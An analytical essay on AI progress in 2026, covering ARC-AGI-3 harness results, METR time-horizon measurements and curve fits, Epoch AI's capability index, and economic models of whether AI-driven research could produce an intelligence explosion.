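Better memory management made more difference to Astra's score than any amount of extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The effort setting changes only how the finished model runs, so this result doesn't make Astra's reasoning training irrelevant. TNW also corrects a widespread comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. A month before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled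 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol from retained reasoning and compressed histories.

The news site EconoTimes still reported the same two figures for Astra on 28 October 2026. They may not be the best for long. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared in the user-vote rankings in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "noticeable step-function change", and even the 62.7 per cent is remarkable half a year after every leading model had failed. The organisation had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even when they won. But with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Progress on a single game can be abrupt. ARC Prize noticed that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

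The pattern across the three versions is weaker evidence for abrupt progress in general. ARC Prize designs each version around things that people find easy and current models can't do, so scores start near zero and any progress on those weaknesses looks dramatic. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard success at them as proof of human-level general intelligence.

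### Named ladders of AI levels

Several writers have divided AI progress into named levels, though this doesn't mean that progress must come in steps. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rate systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaFold could be superhuman at predicting protein structures while ChatGPT was only "emerging", the level below competent, as a general system. The levels rank systems without claiming that the gaps are equal, and Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may not be linear.

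OpenAI's five stages, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. These are also categories, but their order implies that systems will learn to act independently before they can invent things. That order is already doubtful. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, which sounds like the work of an innovator. Yet the same model scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness on games that untrained people can finish. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the harness, but a model that depends so heavily on the software around it has hardly completed the agent stage.

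In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe progress as a ladder of generality, which runs from machines built for one task through programmable computers, machine learning and deep learning to pretrained models and models tuned to follow instructions. Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Progress comes from new methods, as it does in Kurzweil's chain, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that the next method will arrive on schedule. They argue that researchers on one rung can't tell how many more there are, or whether improving the current method will get them to the next.

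## What the capability trends of 2019 to 2026 show

Two measures of AI progress seem to disagree, though much of the disagreement comes from their units. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has found that the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line.

### How METR measures a time horizon

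METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures the length of self-contained tasks by paying skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to complete them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

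AI *agents*, which are models equipped with software tools, then attempt each task, usually six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is its ability at these tasks, and β is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

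When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, even though it averages about 50%. GPT-5's horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

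Suppose β is 0.5 and an agent's ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability (α) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 minutes | 35 seconds | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 16 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 64 minutes | 9 minutes | 51% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 hours | 37 minutes | 74% |
| 4 | 5 | 17 hours | 2.5 hours | 89% |
| 5 | 6 | 68 hours | 10 hours | 95% |

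All four columns describe the same agent, but ability grows linearly, both horizons grow exponentially, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Steady progress on a logarithmic scale of task length is always exponential growth in minutes.

The equation doesn't include release dates, though, so ability could have risen sharply one year and stalled the next. The exponential growth in task length is an empirical finding, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge it.

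### The series and its doubling times

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, using 228 tasks instead of the original 170. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
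| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

People quote very different doubling times for this series, often because they are describing different periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
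| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row of the larger set still uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and 89 days means about 17-fold.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The two columns cover largely the same models, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

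*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

#### The correction and the 16-hour limit

In March, METR fixed a mistake in its *regularisation*, a technique that pulls estimates towards moderate values so that a few odd results don't make them extreme. METR (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

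Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models can't already do. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the others. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The part of a chart above 16 hours therefore shows little about how fast the models are improving.

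The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper.

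An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the recent horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

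### The same progress on a linear index

Ho and colleagues point out that a single benchmark can only separate models whose scores on it are not close to 0 or 100 per cent. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by using models that took more than one test to link the tests. Suppose an old model gets 50 per cent on an easy test, a newer one gets 90 per cent on the easy test and 20 per cent on a hard one, and the newest gets 70 per cent on the hard test. The old and newest models have no test in common, but the middle model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so all three can go on one scale.

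On that scale, progress is roughly linear. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The periods differ, so the higher figure isn't clear evidence of acceleration.

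Ho and colleagues' earlier figures show how this fits with the time horizon. On their original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and each point multiplied the horizon by about 40. A year's progress therefore multiplied the horizon by 40^0.55, or about 7.6. That is a doubling every 125 days, close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. The two figures are close partly because Ho and colleagues got the factor of 40 by comparing their scores with METR's horizons.

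Some popular claims look arbitrary when the same progress can be measured on two such different scales. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a horizon that doubles every seven months and concludes that AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable" within six years. Six years of such doublings would lengthen tasks more than a thousandfold, but that figure applies only to task length. On Epoch AI's index, six years at 14 points a year would add 84 points, which can't be converted into a multiple of capability because the index has no true zero.

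### Is the curve exponential or logistic?

Some critics think AI progress is already levelling off. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four benchmark charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, had presented as evidence of exponential improvement. All four benchmarks have a maximum of 100 per cent. One of them, GDPval, compares AI's work with that of professionals. The exponential curve on its chart doubled every 237 days and stood at 87 per cent in early March 2026, so it would have passed that maximum around 21 April.

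Splained is right that an exponential makes no sense for such scores. On GPQA Diamond, scores had already risen from about 12 to 94 per cent, and the eight latest models were all below the fitted curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from academic experts, no model on the chart had reached 40 per cent. Splained thought a straight line would fit those nine scores about as well as an exponential.

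But Splained also takes the S-curves as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because percentage scores flatten near their maximum even when ability keeps rising steadily.

Task length has no such maximum, so it is a better measure for detecting a slowdown. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It adds that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, the problem that Sandberg and colleagues described.

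#### A published comparison of fits

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They also tried models that multiply a base curve by a reasoning curve. Their comparison covers 15 leading AI models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They report the average squared error, and its square root is the error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
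|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The table doesn't compare the curves fairly, although the single S-curve appears to fit best by a clear margin. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where missing by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. The table gives errors in minutes, so the latest models affect the result most. An error of five minutes is small for GPT-5 but about as large as GPT-4's entire horizon. The curves were also fitted using different procedures, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The last row shows how much this matters, because the product of two exponentials does much worse than METR's single exponential, even though it could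 match a single exponential almost perfectly if its reasoning part were tiny.

A better test is whether the S-curve predicted the next models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models near that point, around June 2025, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on those tasks, though it wasn't among the 15 models and the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the larger task set. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's very wide interval.

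The single S-curve therefore failed almost immediately. Ge and colleagues' two-part model is harder to dismiss because it puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, by which time leading models were too good for METR's January tasks to measure properly.

#### What would settle it

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the failed forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a *sigmoid* is an S-curve). He ranks second the official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that new installations would level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but this doesn't show when one will end, and he thinks anyone who predicts an early end should explain what will cause it.

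For people with no such explanation, Alexander suggests *Lindy's law*, by which a process is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least x more is

T / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander's rule sets at the last time the trend changed shape. If progress really sped up in the spring of 2024, then by late 2026 T is only about two and a half, and the chance of another change within two years, in either direction, is 44 per cent. We also have evidence beyond the trend's age, since Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027.

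On a third, logarithmic reading, exponentially growing inputs produce linear gains, with no ceiling nearby. This reading gains support if progress slows in proportion when growth in compute slows. If progress nearly stops while inputs are still growing quickly, an S-curve is more likely.

Given enough time, the horizon data could also distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is at half the level of the exponential it first followed. One doubling time later it is at a third, and two doubling times later at a fifth. With a doubling time of four months, the gap is ninefold a year after the inflection point. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it, so a threefold gap could easily go unnoticed in a single model, but a ninefold gap probably wouldn't. To find a slowdown early, researchers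 need more long tasks with measured human times and several models from both before and after the suspected slowdown. They should also choose which curves to compare and how to measure error before the next models come out.

### Has progress sped up?

A piecewise-linear fit allows the slope to change at some date. On a logarithmic chart, METR's series looks like a shallow line up to about 2024 and a steeper one afterward. Epoch AI found that its index also rose faster after April 2024. It found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI's test could easily have missed a change there.

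This pattern fits the arrival of reinforcement learning, since developers can automatically check whether a program runs or a sum is right. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

Some of the acceleration in METR's series may come from its unit, task length. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

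The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. This probably exaggerates the growth measured during 2024. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both above 30 minutes, the horizon still grew more than fivefold in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. That is slower than the 89 days METR measured from 2024 on, but much faster than the long-run 196 days. This check is rough because it rests on noisy measurements of only two models, but I think it makes it unlikely that the whole acceleration is an artefact.

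#### A jump or a steeper line

A second acceleration may have occurred at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential information, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis.

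In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well.

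A jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart at first. On dprkay's figures, the new trend is 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. After six months, the steeper line is 7 points above the old trend, and so is a line that jumped 7 points and kept the old slope. A year later, the steeper line is 21 points above the old trend, while the line that jumped is still 7 above it. The data cover only one year since October 2025, so the next few models should help a lot in telling the two apart.

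For now, the acceleration is much clearer in Anthropic's record than elsewhere. OpenAI's rate over almost the same period, 16.4 points a year, is close to the older trend, although the two companies don't calculate their indices in exactly the same way.

### Is 50 per cent success enough?

Many people prefer the 80 per cent horizon because an employee who failed at half their tasks would soon lose the job. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80 per cent, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February estimates were about an hour at 80 per cent and 14.5 hours at 50 per cent.

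GPT-5's two figures can also be used to test Ord's suggestion that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. With a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes, that model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. The measured horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts.

Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It reports that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 per cent one, and expects the same at higher reliability levels. If that's right, the reliability required affects when AI becomes useful for a given job much more than it affects the shape of the trend.

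### Are the tasks like real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring and rarely involve other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

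METR's human times are also for people new to the project, such as a freelancer in their first week. An employee who already knows the code could often finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon represents less than two hours of that employee's work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents succeeded in actual work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. In one breakdown, it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

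If we put these numbers into METR's equation, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, we get a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, a little slower than METR's recent trend, and both values are far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each month. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, real progress was faster than we calculated.

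Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities at work. Naam estimates that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He is convincing about the level, but five months of data from inside one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is much weaker evidence about the growth rate, and the 50 per cent figures since March don't show as large a shortfall.

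In its November update, METR tested models on some work that no program can score. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't tell whether this kind of judgement is improving as fast as models' ability to complete longer programming tasks, because there isn't yet a comparable series of measurements for it.

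## Can intelligence speed up its own growth?

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. If such systems keep improving and helping, each advance could speed up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

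Good's conclusion needs another premise. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1, its successor adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none reaches 2. If every generation adds 1 and takes a year to build, progress is linear. Growth is exponential if each doubling takes as long as the last, and faster than exponential if each takes less time. Good therefore has to assume that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. The philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

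Thorstad argues that this is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. They usually mean *hyperbolic* growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that world population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 paper extended the curve and got an infinite population by 2026.

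Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In the "fizzle", intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the work put into it, so reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing. For example, 1,024 units of work bring a gain of 10 (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024). Adding those 10 units to the original work raises the gain to 10.014, and another round barely changes it. In the "combustion", AI systems join a world economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "explosion", a system quickly reinvests its gains in better software and more hardware. The fizzle depends on the same assumption as premise 2 of the hierarchy argument, that equal gains require multiplying resources.

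### Do discoveries get harder?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecasts in their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the *complexity brake*.

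Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as his critics feared, because the genome contains it and compresses to about 50 million bytes. Most of the brain's complexity must therefore come from repeated structures and from learning. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution shaped every part of the brain separately, but it doesn't tell us how long people need to work out the design, since even a few lines of code can produce behaviour that takes years to understand.

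Allen and Greaves's premise that building AI requires first understanding how people think has held up less well than their "complexity brake", the idea that research gets harder as it advances. Developers built today's language models by training large networks, without that understanding. Research on those networks may also get harder, but findings from neuroscience can't show whether it does.

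In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet treated science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, yet he judged that physics had progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He blamed bottlenecks that get worse as a field grows. Newcomers have more to learn, each researcher covers a narrower area, and keeping up with everyone else's work gets harder.

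Yudkowsky had given a possible answer to Chollet four years earlier. Human inventors have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could use its inventions to improve its own intelligence. AI may therefore be able to do more than the history of science suggests. Chollet's evidence also depends on how one measures scientific progress. If physicists doubled the accuracy of their measurements every decade, one person could count each doubling as an equal step, and another could call the progress exponential.

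#### Research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure the problem by comparing the growth of a technology with the research effort behind it. Thorstad relies on their best-known case, Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the doublings continued only because companies put in much more labour and money. Thorstad finds a similar decline in medicine. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

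These figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the chip example is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. Over 43 years of Moore's law, chip capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold in that period, so research effort had to rise 18-fold, or just over four doublings, to keep up the pace. Each doubling of effort therefore supported about five doublings of capacity. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problems.

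Thorstad can reply that chips couldn't do research, and that twice as much hardware needn't amount to twice as many researchers. That objection is reasonable, but it is separate from the argument that research productivity is falling. Falling productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls faster than AI increases research effort.

### The standard model

Economists express this race between difficulty and effort in an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995:

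growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and S is research effort. The growth rate is proportional, so 0.1 means that A grows by about 10 per cent a year. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples.

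With a fixed number of human researchers, A keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If research effort grows exponentially, A also settles into exponential growth, at λ/β times the growth rate of the effort. This ratio is easier to estimate than either exponent because it is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort, which was about five for chips.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that S is proportional to A because more efficient methods let the same chips do more research. Substituting A for S gives

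growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is faster than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 0.5, this is about 93 per cent as long when λ = 0.6 and about 107 per cent when λ = 0.4.

Those percentages look similar, but they compound. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

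| Doublings of A | Increase in A | Years if λ = 0.6 | Years if λ = 0.5 | Years if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| 40 | about a trillionfold | 14.0 | 40 | 209 |

When λ is 0.6, A reaches infinity just before year 15. No real quantity does that, so the model must stop applying at some point, for example when methods approach the best possible ones. When λ is 0.4, growth never stops, but A eventually rises only as the tenth power of time. For the first decade, an outside observer might struggle to tell the three cases apart.

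### Estimates of the feedback

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the ratio λ/β in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central guess was 1.2, slightly above the threshold, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 included both growth that fizzles out and a very fast explosion. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

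Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that research effort is proportional to A. They break the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

1. When research effort rises by 1 per cent, by what percentage does efficiency eventually rise? This is λ/β. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes it 1.
2. When a model gains one point on Epoch AI's index, by how much does research effort rise?
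3. When efficiency rises, how many points does the next model gain? They use 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase (a factor of e).

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The second link is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be. They get 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. A point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

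They then compare this threshold with the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain is for Opus 4.8.

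The result is less certain than it looks, mainly because of the first link. The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 study, but Epoch AI's newer best guess is tenfold. With research effort still tripling, tenfold growth raises the first link from 1 to 2.1. Here is the strength of the whole loop under both assumptions. A loop with a strength above 1 is self-sustaining.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | AI doubles research effort over 16 points | AI quadruples it |
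|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Published figures alone can therefore put the result of the calculation on either side of the threshold. Some considerations point the other way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort is therefore probably growing faster than threefold a year, which would weaken the first link. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

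In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam puts the loop much further from the threshold, estimating that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Most of the gap between the two estimates could come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers and threefold growth in efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

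These estimates are all averages over past models, but the second link has probably been getting stronger. GPT-5 was far more useful to researchers than GPT-4, while GPT-2 was hardly more useful than GPT-1. So a loop that was too weak over the past two years could become strong enough later.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs, with nearly all the rest going on experiments. Suppose a project's time is split equally between thinking and waiting for experiments. An AI system that does the thinking ten times as fast would make the project only about 1.8 times as fast, and one that thinks infinitely fast would only double its speed.

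This limit disappears if more thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing better ones or by testing ideas on smaller models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far this is possible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and looked at how the mix changed with their relative prices. In the first version of their economic model, labour and compute were good substitutes. The second version accounted for the fact that experiments at the scale of the best current models keep getting more expensive. In that version, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back the other. The data came from only four companies and aren't enough to show which version is right.

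Training compute could block the loop in another way. Some new methods help only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more hardware.

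Even with enough compute, the gains may come in spurts. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making an existing program run faster. If that program already runs at 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, even unlimited intelligence can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard.

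The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy gains had gone, but a self-improving AI system would soon face the same situation.

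More money can loosen some of these limits. Better models bring in revenue to buy more chips and data, which lead to better models. That loop takes longer than a change in software because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large speed-up. If Claude finished 26 per cent of a project instantly, and people took as long as before over the rest, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast.

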